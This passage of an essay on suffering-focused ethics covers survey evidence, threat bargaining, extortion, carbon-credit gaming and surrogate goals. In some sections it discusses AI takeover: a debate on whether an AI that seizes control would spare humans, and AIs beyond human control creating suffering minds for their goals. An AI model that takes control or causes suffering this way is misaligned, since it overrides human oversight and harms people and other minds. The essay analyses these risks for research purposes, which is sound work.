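The most detailed evidence on whether the wider public has enough concern comes from *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), which reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In the first, Americans imagined a world of 1,000 people, some always extremely happy, with experiences like falling in love, and the rest always extremely unhappy, with experiences like torture. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its non-existence. The average answer was about 76 percent, or roughly three happy people for every unhappy one.

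Participants may have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love. Caviola and colleagues therefore ran another version with mild experiences and told participants that the happiness and unhappiness were equally intense, so that people who lived through an hour of each would consider that the two cancelled out. The average fell to about 62 percent, still well above half. But the most common answer was 51 percent, and 37 percent of participants thought that 50 or 51 percent was enough, so a large minority gave suffering no extra weight.

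The extra weight disappeared when participants considered adding one person to a world of neutral lives. They thought adding an extremely happy person was about as good as adding an extremely unhappy one was bad.

In a further experiment, which bears more directly on very large disasters, 789 people compared pairs of civilisations that would last for millions of years and have no shortage of resources. One in each pair was ten times larger than the other. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (a strong preference for the smaller civilisation) to 7 (a strong preference for the larger).

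| Inhabitants | 1,000 or 10,000 | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

As the numbers rose, the preference for fewer unhappy people grew stronger, while the preference for more happy people weakened and then reversed. Some participants mentioned overcrowding even though the instructions ruled it out, which may explain part of the reversal.

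The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites these answers as evidence that preventing futures full of misery is not a fringe priority. It also cites a 2017 survey that asked 14,866 people what a future civilisation should strive for. About a third ranked "minimizing suffering" highest, making it the most popular aim. In a pilot study of 172 people by Caviola's team, participants wanted roughly 100 happy people for every unhappy one before they would push a button to create a new world.

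These results make it hard to claim that most people don't care about suffering, but they don't measure how large d is. Respondents gave up nothing by answering. In most of the questions, they also weighed suffering against happiness, or against creating more happy people, whereas a real majority would weigh a protective measure against cheaper food, faster computers or lower taxes.

The answers imply different values of d depending on which of them we extend to very large numbers. Suppose one unhappy person cancels out three happy ones, as people judged in the first experiment. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example of a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals and 10²⁵ unhappy ones, the suffering would then reduce the future's value by three parts in ten billion. Almost any real measure would reduce it by more than that. For d to reach the 0.4 percent assumed earlier, there would have to be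 about one unhappy individual for every 750 happy ones.

Extending the results for the large civilisations instead suggests that the suffering in the same future could outweigh all the happiness, because additional happy people would add less and less value while every additional unhappy person would count in full. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's article, this difference will probably persist, and perhaps grow, at astronomical scales, though no experiment has tested this. The largest civilisation in the experiment had ten billion inhabitants at a time.

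Other findings suggest caution about the more hopeful answer. In some experiments by Caviola and colleagues, participants cared so much about the average that they preferred adding suffering people to an already miserable world, as long as the newcomers suffered less than everyone else. Reflection, however, strengthened the preference for the better total. The researchers also describe an earlier study in which people would pay about the same to help 2,000 birds as 200,000. If people judge a future by its average, or hardly notice its size, even an enormous amount of suffering may not concern them much when it is thinly spread.

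### Indifference and cruelty

Mild concern and indifference can look alike in practice, but an indifferent majority has d = 0 and would not accept even the smallest sacrifice unprompted. Gloor describes an AI with no preference against suffering, which would create suffering minds for the slightest benefit to its goals. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* attributes much of the harm in factory farming and war to "a combination of expedience and indifference". A minority facing an indifferent majority has to find a measure that requires no sacrifice from the majority or make up for that sacrifice itself.

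An agent can also have the right preference and still act as if it were indifferent. Another of Gloor's examples is an AI that wants as much happiness as possible and would rather not cause suffering. If processes that suffer would let it produce more happiness, and it judged that the extra happiness outweighed the suffering, it would use them as readily as an AI that cared only about paperclips. In the notation used here, its d is positive but smaller than c.

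Gloor argues that an easily satisfied agent may be less safe than a demanding one if it is indifferent to suffering, even though it could give up resources with little loss to its goals. His example is a "paperclip protector" that wants only to keep a single paperclip safe. It has almost no other use for the matter it controls, so it could devote enormous resources to calculations that help protect the paperclip, and some of those calculations might involve suffering. A paperclip maximiser would want the same matter for paperclips. Gloor notes that the protector may be easier to compromise with, but someone would have to offer it a compromise.

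Some people want others to suffer, so their d is below zero. Gloor mentions religious fundamentalists who might build an AI to punish sinners. He also considers a future in which every living person receives a planet or galaxy and may do anything there. Even if only one person in a million used this freedom to torture others, that would be about 8,000 people. Nearly everyone else might be horrified, but that would protect no one unless it led to a rule that applied in every territory. Mild concern therefore works better when people decide together than when anyone can act alone.

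### Whether a trace of kindness would spare humans

The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares have debated a version of this problem in which humanity is the weak party. Suppose an AI takes control of the world and cares about humans only a tiny amount. It might spare them if it valued their survival more than the minute share of its resources it would have to leave them.

In a discussion under Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano pointed out that humans care at least a little about what weaker creatures want. For example, people to some extent want cows to get what the cows themselves want, rather than just liking how cows look. Since this kind of concern arose in humans, he thought it unreasonable to be almost certain that AI systems would have none. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent.

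Soares granted that even a trillionth of an AI's resources might give humans an enjoyable future if the AI cared in precisely the right way, but he doubted that it would care that way. He said he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish become creatures that understood friendship. An AI might similarly prefer something else to humans as they are, and use even the trillionth on that. Christiano replied that most people who tried to help weaker creatures would stop if the creatures hated the help, and that stopping did not require an unusually precise form of kindness.

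Another participant asked why an AI with a trace of kindness would not also have a trace of cruelty, such as a taste for watching its enemies suffer. Christiano accepted that an AI might have wishes that conflicted with human ones. He had objected only to the idea that it would kill people out of indifference.

The disagreement is partly about facts nobody has observed yet, but Soares's fish example also applies to human majorities. A majority may be willing to spend a little on animals or artificial minds and still not choose what the minority asked for. For example, a government might agree to fund animal welfare but spend the money on wildlife parks when the campaigners wanted better conditions on farms. A minority that relies on the majority's goodwill therefore needs to show that its measure is a good use of that goodwill.

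### Dangers people have not noticed

People cannot act on their concern about a danger they have never heard of. *Non-Negligible* notes that our ancestors could not have imagined the effects of nuclear weapons, and argues that future technologies may cause suffering in ways nobody can yet foresee. No survey can measure how much people would give up to prevent such outcomes. General precautions might still guard against some of them.

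Even a danger people have heard of may seem too unlikely to deserve attention. The value of d used earlier is what the majority would give up to avoid an outcome that would otherwise be certain. If the outcome has only a 1 percent chance, a majority that weighs outcomes by their probability would give up a hundredth as much, or 0.004 percent instead of 0.4 percent, and one that ignores small probabilities would give up nothing. The threat that the minority might win a fight does not shrink in this way, so a bargain based on that threat may still work when mild concern is too weak.

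*Non-Negligible* replies that s-risks could come about in many independent ways. If digital minds turned out to be impossible, for instance, factory farming could still spread. If there were ten independent dangers, each with a 1 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be almost 10 percent. This is a good reason to take the whole category seriously, but a measure that prevents only one of the ten removes only about one percentage point of risk. Measures that guard against several dangers at once are therefore much easier to justify to a mildly concerned majority.

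Learning about a risk also takes time, which adds to the sacrifice a measure requires. Someone who would gladly give up a few dollars to prevent an s-risk may not be willing to spend a week finding out which measure would help. If everyone is in this position, nobody looks for the measure even though everyone would support it. A small group that cares enough to do the research can change this without paying anyone else. The case for relying on mild concern is strongest here, because the majority lacks information that a minority can supply with few resources.

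### When many groups ask

The minority is unlikely to be the only group asking the majority for a small concession. Other groups may each ask for one because they dread the loss of a language or a sacred place, or the end of natural human reproduction.

If the majority is indifferent, each group has to use its own power to obtain its measure. It can do so only if the majority's loss from the measure, c, is no greater than the group's share of power, p. The majority's total loss therefore cannot exceed the groups' combined share of power. If 250 groups each have a 0.01 percent share, the majority's total loss is at most 2.5 percent.

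Concessions made from courtesy have no such limit. Suppose the majority grants every request that would take no more than 0.4 percent of what it has, regardless of who asks. The same 250 groups could then ask for 100 percent in total. Even if each concession took 0.4 percent of whatever the majority had left, the majority would lose about 63 percent. No majority would allow this. It would cap its total concessions or start refusing requests, so the amount it would give up for one group depends on how many others are asking. If it were willing to give up 1 percent in total and split this equally, each of the 250 groups could get only 0.004 percent.

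The problem is less severe if the majority acts from its own concern about the outcome rather than a general wish to oblige. Most people have some objection to torture, but they may have none to the loss of a ritual they have never heard of. Some measures also satisfy several groups at once. A rule against creating computer programs that suffer could please animal advocates, religious groups and people who expect to exist as digital minds.

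A majority that makes concessions without asking for anything in return also has to decide whom to believe. Anyone can claim to dread an outcome, and a group that gives up nothing has little reason not to exaggerate. Giving up something valuable shows that a group cares, so a sincere minority might offer a small concession even when the majority could easily adopt the measure without one. But the offer also reveals that the minority is willing to give something up to prevent the outcome, which is useful information for anyone considering a threat.

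## The case that bargaining exposes those who care most to extortion

Once a minority offers resources to prevent an outcome, even people who had no intention of causing it have a reason to threaten it. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Whether he gives up the resources or lets the animals suffer, he will probably think the world would have been better if Alice had never existed.

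Cheap compromises and Alice's threat both work because something that hardly matters to one side matters enormously to the other. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people who hold the correct moral view may be less likely than others to make threats. Such people could therefore lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

One participant in an online discussion of s-risks went further and claimed that almost all such risks exist because some civilisations hate suffering, which gives others a reason to use it against them. If so, spreading concern about suffering could increase it. Another participant thought it just as plausible that such civilisations reduce total suffering, and neither had evidence that could settle the matter.

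### How Nash modelled threats

In the bargains described earlier, the disagreement point was either a fight or life as before. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his theory to situations where threats can play a role. In his model, each side first commits to a threat. Once both sides know the threats, each states what it wants. If the demands are compatible, each side gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both must carry out their threats. In an earlier version for the RAND Corporation, Nash (1950) explained that one can derive the solution either from axioms or from a model of the negotiation.

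The threats set the disagreement point, so each side chooses its threat for the effect on the final agreement and may threaten something it would hate to do.

Suppose there are 100 units of resources, which the two sides can transfer freely and value equally. The majority holds 90 and the minority holds 10. The majority can use up 1 unit to cause an outcome that the minority would give up L units to avoid. If they fail to agree, the majority has 89 and the minority's position is worth 10 − L. An agreement saves the majority's 1 unit and the minority's L, a total of 1 + L. Nash's rule divides this equally, so the majority ends up with 89 + (1 + L)/2. This is (L − 1)/2 more than it started with, and the difference comes from the minority.

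| Minority's loss if the majority carries out the threat (L) | Minority's position without agreement | Payment | What the minority keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| 15 | −5 | 7 | 3 |
| 21 | −11 | 10 | 0 |

The majority gains from a threat whenever carrying it out would hurt the minority more than the majority. The more the minority cares, the more it concedes, until at L = 21 it has nothing left to concede.

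This is consistent with the earlier point that strong feelings do not affect a group's terms under Nash's rule, because L measures how much the group would give up to avoid this particular outcome. A minority that would give up 15 units is in a worse position than one that would give up 5.

The formula does not include the majority's 90 units. A group with only 2 units could make the same threat and get the same amount from the minority, if it could cause the same harm using 1 unit. The minority therefore has to worry about anyone who can cause the outcome with few units, and several such groups could make demands one after another.

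The minority can also make threats. If it can spend 1 unit to inflict a loss of M on the majority, its payment falls to (L − M)/2, so with L = 15 and M = 5 it would pay 5 instead of 7. But people who care about little are hard to threaten. A minority facing an indifferent majority would have to threaten the majority's wealth or safety, and many people who want to prevent suffering would refuse to do that.

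### Why a threat depends on commitment

Suppose the minority refuses to hand over the 7 units. The majority can then do nothing and keep its 90 units, or carry out the threat and have 89. The minority has already refused, so causing the harm gains the majority nothing. A minority that foresees this will refuse, and the majority will receive nothing from it.

Nash avoids the problem by assuming that something compels both sides to carry out their threats. His model shows what people could extort if they could bind themselves in this way. It doesn't show whether they can, and most of the pessimists' case depends on that.

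A reputation can sometimes replace a binding commitment. A majority that expects to deal with many minorities might give up 1 unit to carry out a threat against the first, so that the second believes a similar threat and hands over 7. This works better the more similar threats someone makes and the more widely others hear about them.

Threats also become easier to believe when they are less drastic. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) has chapters on randomised threats and on threats that leave something to chance. Instead of threatening certain harm, the majority could threaten that, if the minority refuses, it will start a process that has a 20 percent chance of causing the harm. With L = 15, the minority would then expect to lose 3 units and the majority 0.2, so the payment is 1.4, which is less than the majority would get by threatening certain harm.

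Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that superintelligent AI could make iron-clad contracts possible, so that people could trade without trusting each other. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill's summary of their essay, warns that some groups could modify themselves or make binding commitments to produce things that others regard as bad. Someone who can bind herself to keep a promise can usually bind herself to carry out a threat in the same way.

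The easier it is to commit, the more easily a minority can make honest deals that both sides will keep, but the more it has to fear from threats. This weakens the optimistic argument in the situations where it looks strongest. The minority would do best under a system that enforces promises but not threats.

### What rare threats could destroy

Giving in to an extortionist at least prevents the threatened outcome. The greater danger is that people will sometimes refuse or misunderstand one another, and the extortionist will carry out the threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a small risk of this can remove much of the expected value of a future in which groups bargain freely.

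Suppose that 99 percent of all resources produce good things and 1 percent goes to carrying out threats. If a fully good future has a value of 1, the good part contributes 0.99. If a unit of resources spent on harm counts 100 times as much as a unit spent on good, the harmful part subtracts 1.00. The total is −0.01, so this future is slightly worse than nothing even though almost all of it is good.

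The result depends heavily on the weight given to harm. If harms count 10 times as much as benefits, the same future has a value of 0.89. If they count 3 times as much, close to the average answer in Caviola and colleagues' first experiment, it has a value of 0.96. Most people might therefore regard the executed threats as terrible but still consider the future excellent, while people who give suffering far more weight would wish that future had never happened.

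Executed threats could cancel the gains from trade long before they made the whole future bad. Suppose trade raises the value of the future from 0.5 to 0.9 for someone who counts harms 100 times as much. That person would lose the entire gain if executed threats used up about 0.4 percent of resources.

This could happen even if bads do not matter more in themselves, because they could take far fewer resources to produce than the goods that would make up for them. Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider views on which the future can only be so good, and views that count goods and bads separately, so that extra good cannot make up for bad once the good has reached its limit. They ask whether a "mostly-great" future is likely on each view, assuming that executed threats use a small but meaningful share of resources.

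| Limit to how good the future can be? | How goods and bads count | Is a mostly-great future likely? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Together, with bads not much heavier | Likely |
| Yes | Together, with bads much heavier | Unlikely |
| Yes | Separately | Unlikely, and the total is probably zero or negative |
| No | Bads not much heavier | Uncertain |
| No | Bads much heavier | Unlikely |

The fourth row is also uncertain because people who always want more resources have little to gain from trading with one another, even if nobody makes threats. If people could prevent threats, this would be the main remaining obstacle in Moorhouse and MacAskill's analysis.

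A minority concerned about worst-case outcomes usually holds a view on which a mostly-great future is unlikely. The people with the most to gain from cheap compromises would therefore also lose the most if a threat were carried out. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that we should try hard to prevent such threats, even if doing so requires sacrifices.

They do not estimate how often people would carry out threats, and they say they have not looked into the subject in depth. Little public research exists, partly because writing about threats may make them more likely. The calculations show that a small number of executed threats could matter a great deal, but they do not show that any threats would be executed.

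### Factories that made waste in order to destroy it

Some companies have caused harm so that others would pay them to stop, without needing to threaten anyone. The best-documented case involves HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. HFC-23 traps thousands of times as much heat as the same mass of carbon dioxide. Factories can burn it cheaply, but they have no reason to unless someone pays or compels them.

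Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, factories could earn a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that they kept out of the atmosphere. Countries with emissions targets could buy these credits instead of reducing their own emissions. Burning one tonne of HFC-23 earned thousands of credits. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, factories could destroy the gas for less than €1 per credit, while credits sold for more than €24 at their peak in 2008.

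The carbon-market researchers Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss examined the four Russian plants that earned credits for burning HFC-23 or another potent gas, SF6. *Has JI reduced GHG emissions?* (2015) explains that they compared the plants' monitoring reports with historical and projected waste levels. Rule changes created a natural test. Three of the projects originally calculated credits in a way that removed the incentive to make extra waste. They dropped these safeguards in June 2011, and the new calculation applied retroactively from January 2010. The fourth project never had such safeguards.

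Waste rose abruptly at all four plants once producing more of it would earn more credits, and it stayed high. Most of the increase came from more waste per unit of product, so greater demand for the products cannot explain it. At one plant, waste SF6 rose from 2 percent to 16.9 percent of the amount of useful SF6, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the four plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66 to 79 percent of all the credits they earned while no safeguards applied.

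Yeo (2015) points out in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* that the damage came from the buyers of the credits, who could use them to avoid reducing their own emissions. The buyers had paid for a reduction that did not take place. The additional gas itself did not do the damage, because the plants burned it.

The timing is strong evidence that the credits caused the increase, but does not prove what the managers intended. Kollmuss told reporters that the researchers could not prove fraud, according to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*. The company that owned the plants did not respond to requests for comment.

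Plants in developing countries behaved similarly under a larger scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). Schneider found in *Perverse incentives under the CDM* that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not earn credits for destroying it. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, reported that one plant stopped making HCFC-22 when it could not earn more credits and started again once it could.

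That scheme's overall effect is less clear. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, found that some projects received far too many credits and others far too few, and that these errors may have cancelled out. This is consistent with the evidence that individual plants responded to the payments, but it means that the total excess credits at the worst plants do not measure the scheme's effect on the climate.

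The Russian plants did not make threats. They made no demand and did not commit to doing anything if the buyers refused to pay. The scheme already guaranteed payment for every tonne destroyed, so to earn more they only had to produce more. Carrying out a threat leaves the threatener worse off, and she hopes she won't have to do it. The plants made money each time they produced the gas, so the question of whether they would carry out a threat never arose.

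A minority that pays others to avoid causing suffering could create the same incentive. In Tomasik's example, negative utilitarians pay other factions to use painless algorithms. If they pay for each program a faction converts, the faction can make money by planning painful programs it does not need. The Russian safeguards suggest paying only for reductions below historical levels. But a new technology has no historical level, and some factories in the Clean Development Mechanism raised production during the years used to set the baseline.

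### Telling an offer from a threat

In 2011, the European Union decided to stop accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market from May 2013. That November, Xie Fei, a Chinese finance ministry official, relayed the factories' response to a reporter, saying, "If there's no trading of credits, they'll stop incinerating the gases." EIA's *China threat to vent super greenhouse gases in bid to extort billions* called this an attempt at blackmail. Dialogue Earth's *Struggle over “super” greenhouse gas* (2011) reported Xie's reply that he had only passed on the companies' views and that it "was not a threat".

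Both sides agreed about what would happen without payment but disagreed about the baseline to compare it with. An offer makes the other party better off than the baseline if it accepts, while a threat makes it worse off than the baseline if it refuses. So whether Xie was describing the end of a service or making a threat depends on which baseline we choose.

If nobody had ever paid the factories, they would have released the gas, because no law required them to burn it. Measured against that baseline, Europe had been buying a service, which the factories would stop providing when the payments ended. But if the baseline is that polluters ought to clean up their own waste, then demanding payment for it is extortion. Clare Perry of EIA took roughly this position. She noted that the Chinese credits were worth more than €1.6 billion even at a record low price, while destroying the gas would have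 cost about €43.5 million. A price 37 times the cost suggests that the buyers made a bad deal, but a seller can overcharge for a service without making a threat.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's example suggests another baseline, a world in which the other party never existed. By this standard Alice is an extortionist, but so is almost everyone else whom a concerned minority might pay. Animal advocates would prefer a world without factory farms, so a farmer who accepted money to keep fewer hens would count as an extortionist too.

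A moral baseline is even less useful for moral trade. Victoria thinks Paul should not eat meat, so she sees him as asking for a reward for doing what he ought to do anyway, while he thinks he is offering to give up something harmless. People who agreed about what they owed each other would have little need for such trades.

The most useful question for a minority deciding whom to pay is what the other party would do if it knew nobody would ever pay. If it would cause the harm anyway, a payment can prevent harm without encouraging more. If it would not, it is causing the harm because it might be paid to stop.

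The earlier figures show why this matters more than the size of the payment. Suppose an activity would reduce the minority's position from 10 units to 5. In the first case, the majority gains 1 unit from the activity, as farmers gain from crowding animals together. In the second, the majority loses 1 unit and would do it only to pressure the minority. If payment were impossible, the majority would go ahead in the first case and have 91 units, but in the second it would do nothing and keep its 90.

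| | Offer to stop | Threat to start |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the activity on the majority | Gains 1 | Loses 1 |
| Minority's position if payment were impossible | 5 | 10 |
| Payment under Nash's rule | 3 | 2 |
| Minority's position after paying | 7 | 8 |
| Majority's position after the payment | 93 | 92 |

Compared with a world without such payments, the honest deal leaves the minority 2 units better off and the threat leaves it 2 units worse off, even though the minority pays more for the honest deal. The majority gains 2 units either way, so it has an incentive to make a threat look like an offer.

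A party seeking payment can hide what it would do without the money. Alice, for example, could open a small, unprofitable farm and claim to be in the business. The Russian plants were easier to judge because their records showed how much waste they had produced before they could earn credits. At the plant where SF6 waste had risen so much, a buyer applying the test would pay to destroy waste only up to the old rate of 2 percent.

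### Refusing to pay and outlawing threats

The simplest defence is never to give in to threats. If Alice is certain that Bob will refuse, threatening him takes effort and gains her nothing. The policy can make sense even if some people carry out their threats. With L = 15, the minority loses 7 units each time it gives in, and 15 units each time it refuses and the threat is carried out. It therefore loses less on average by refusing if fewer than about 47 percent of threateners follow through, even before counting the threats that refusal deters.

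This works only if the threatener learns about the policy in time and believes it. If Alice commits first, Bob must choose between losing 7 units and losing 15, which gives him a strong reason to abandon his policy. If both commit firmly without knowing that the other has done so, Alice carries out the threat and the animals suffer. This is the result that a minority focused on avoiding the worst case most wants to prevent. Bob also has to tell threats from offers, because refusing everything that resembles a threat would rule out many of the cheap compromises he could otherwise make.

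A law against threats would spare potential victims from standing firm alone. Most countries already punish blackmail and refuse to enforce contracts signed under duress. The majority might want to extend such laws for its own sake, because its members disagree about many things and each group within it probably dreads something that another group could threaten to do.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are not convinced that groups with different values could agree on a legal system that reliably prevents such threats, or that it would be stable. People who expect to gain from threats have reason to oppose the law or demand something in return for accepting it. The law would also need to define a threat, and the dispute about HFC-23 shows how easily each side can choose a baseline that suits it. A ban on obvious extortion, such as Alice's original demand, seems achievable wherever courts have authority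 over everyone involved, but it would do much less to prevent harms that people can present as ordinary business.

### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Other proposals accept that people will make threats, and aim to reduce the harm those threats do. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggested giving an AI system an additional goal that would draw threats away from the things its owner cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) proposes methods for doing this with agents based on language models.

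Suppose an AI agent bargains on Bob's behalf, and Alice can threaten to mistreat animals. The agent's designers also make it care about preventing a harmless event, such as someone printing a particular meaningless number, exactly as much as preventing the mistreatment. Alice can then get the same concession by threatening to print the number. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she prints the number and no animal suffers.

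A surrogate goal doesn't prevent the loss of resources to extortion, because Bob still pays whenever the agent gives in. But it does address Moorhouse and MacAskill's other worry, the damage from executed threats. Alice can expect the same payments as before, so she has less reason to resist a surrogate goal than a policy of refusal. The designers also don't have to work out who has the stronger bargaining position.

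Alice must believe that the agent really cares about the number and choose to threaten that instead of the animals. The designers could encourage her by making the agent less willing to give in to threats against the animals. But if she overlooked the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, the agent would respond to a real threat in a way Bob might not want. *Implementing surrogate goals* therefore focuses on agents that respond to both threats in the same way. This avoids the problem but gives Alice no reason to switch, unless printing the number is slightly easier for her.

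Surrogate goals are a special case of *safe Pareto improvements*, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. They considered people who delegate their decisions to agents and can change the agents' instructions beforehand. A change is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves everyone at least as well off as the original instructions would have, however the agents would have behaved. The people do not have to predict who would win the negotiation.

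An example is the threat with L = 15 and a payment of 7. Each cell gives the change in the majority's position, then the change in the minority's.

| What the agents do | Original instructions | With a harmless surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Threat, and the minority's agent pays | +7, −7 | +7, −7 |
| Threat, and the minority's agent refuses | −1, −15 | −1, 0 |

The minority does better in the last row, and nobody does worse in any row. This holds only if the agents behave as they would have under the original instructions. If the minority's agent knew that a refusal would now do no harm, it would refuse every time. The majority would then lose its payments and have a reason to return to the real threat. The minority's agent must therefore treat the harmless event as if 15 units were at stake.

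*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) widens the definition to any change of strategies that guarantees such an improvement, and describes a method called renegotiation. Each side submits a computer program to play for it. If the two programs would otherwise reach a wasteful outcome, they replace it with one that is better for at least one side and worse for neither. In the example, the threat would still meet a refusal, but the two programs would then jointly cancel the harm.

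A later paper, *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), is about inferring such improvements without first deciding which equilibrium the players will reach. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player would want to change only their own. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) examines how widely these improvements can help.

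These methods suit AI agents better than human movements. A designer can give an agent a new aim and may be able to show others how the agent will behave. Animal advocates cannot make themselves dread a meaningless number, and nobody would believe them if they claimed to. For now, a human minority has to rely mainly on the law, on its reputation for refusing to give in to threats, and on choosing carefully what it agrees to pay for.

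## What protection costs those who must provide it

A minority that never gives in to threats may still be unable to get protection honestly, because buying a measure and relying on goodwill both work only if the majority would lose just a small share of what it values. The earlier examples assumed half a percent, but a real majority's loss depends on its values, whether it can replace whatever causes the harm, how many people have to cooperate, and what their competitors do.

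### Values that modest resources can satisfy

If a protective measure uses a tenth of the majority's resources, a majority with *linear values* loses a tenth of what it values, because it gains equally from every unit. A majority with *satiable values* gets nearly everything it wants from modest resources, so it loses very little.

Let x be the share of all resources that the majority keeps. A linear majority values this share at x. A satiable majority might value it at 1.001x/(x + 0.001), so a thousandth of all resources would give it about half of what it wants.

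| Share of resources given up | Cost share with linear values | Cost share with satiable values |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 99% | 9% |

A minority with a thousandth of the power could obtain half of all resources from the satiable majority, but only a thousandth of them from the linear majority. This is a much stronger form of the diminishing-returns effect described earlier.

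A deal also requires little from the majority if the minority's wants are limited and easily met. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a small fraction of all resources might be enough for a near-best future by the standards of many easily satisfied views. A deal is hardest when both sides always want more.

Satiable values make protection easier to accept when it uses up resources, but not when it restricts what people may do with the resources they keep. If raising animals for meat is part of someone's idea of a good life, a ban takes that part away however much land they own.

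Most people have both kinds of wish, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect them to spend more and more on the linear kind as they get richer. Linear wishes can be altruistic, but they don't have to be. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies, or want ever more shrines to their own image.

We can only guess how common people with approximately linear preferences will be. The Forethought essay's guess is that if one person in N is altruistic, altruists will make up roughly 10 in N of this group. If all the altruists have such preferences, that implies about one person in ten does. The other nine would be easy to bargain with, but that helps the minority only if the tenth doesn't end up with most of the power.

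Today's billionaires are not very generous, even though their ordinary needs are met. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, they own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. This is weak evidence about how much people would give up to protect others, since donating to charity differs from accepting a safeguard. Six percent would also more than cover a measure that costs half a percent, if the donors chose to spend it that way.

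### Resources that serve two values at once

Two groups with linear values can still gain from a deal if the same resources can serve both. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, hedonists care only about bliss while another group cares mainly about wisdom. The two groups might create a shared society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, instead of dividing the resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a "hybrid good".

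Suppose each group controls half the resources, and each considers the shared society 80 percent as good as its own ideal. By sharing, each gets 80 percent of what it wants, instead of the 50 percent it would get by using its half separately. But if each considered the shared society only 30 percent as good, both would do better keeping their resources separate.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect little gain from trade between two groups with different linear views who care as much about the far future as about the present. Each group wants the arrangement of matter that produces the most value per unit of resources, which may be very specific. Even two people who want as much happiness as possible may disagree about which kinds of brain produce it most efficiently, or which experiences are best. Any design that combined their ideals would probably be far from the best use of resources by either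 person's standard.

Similar values can even make a deal harder. For example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different deities, and no activity counts as worshipping both. Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob have more in common with each other than with Claudia, but each probably has more to gain from trading with her.

Better technology may make good hybrids rarer. Today, hedonists and people who want everyone's preferences satisfied both support better health care. But if hedonists could design minds, they might aim for ones that feel undifferentiated bliss and have hardly any preferences, which the other group might consider a poor sort of life.

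A weak minority needs a hybrid use of resources that is almost perfect for the majority. A majority with 98 percent of the power will accept a hybrid only if it is at least 98 percent as good as the majority's own ideal. Two detailed visions of utopia are unlikely to be that compatible. But a minority that only wants to prevent suffering does not mind what else the resources produce. A factory that makes paperclips without causing suffering would satisfy both this minority and a paperclip maximiser, even though the maximiser's values are linear. Pessimism about linear views therefore applies less to protection than to shared utopias, provided the majority has no use for the suffering.

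### By-products and harms that people want

Gloor lists several ways an AI beyond human control might cause suffering. It might use worker programs that suffer, or simulate the evolution of life to learn about human psychology or aliens it could meet. Suffering is not the AI's goal in any of his cases, so the AI could in principle get the same results by other means.

Nobody knows how difficult this substitution would be. Gloor is unsure whether worker programs would perform best if they sometimes suffered. He also notes that evolution has produced many minds that can suffer, which weakly suggests that some of the easiest designs can too.

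The cost depends on how much of the majority's activity involves the harmful process, and on how much more the substitute requires. Suppose painful processes use a fraction f of all resources, and painless ones need k times as much to do the same work. Producing the old output then takes 1 + f(k − 1) units of resources instead of 1, so a majority with linear values loses

c = 1 − 1/(1 + f(k − 1)).

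If painful processes use a tenth of all resources, c is about 2 percent when painless substitutes need 20 percent more resources and about 9 percent when they need twice as much. A minority could therefore lower c by funding research into better substitutes before it starts to bargain.

Gloor considers an AI that wants to create as many happy simulated minds as possible but is willing to cooperate with people who want to reduce suffering. It could choose algorithms less prone to suffering as it spread through space, or run fewer or less detailed simulations of the past. He suggests that this might prevent most of the suffering the AI would otherwise cause as a means to its ends, while reducing the number of happy simulations by no more than, say, 15 percent. That figure is a guess in a footnote, with no model or data behind it.

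If a measure required the AI to give up 15 percent of what it valued, a minority would need a power share of at least 15 percent to secure the measure alone. A minority with 2 percent could succeed only if the AI itself were willing to give up about 13 percent of what it valued to avoid the suffering.

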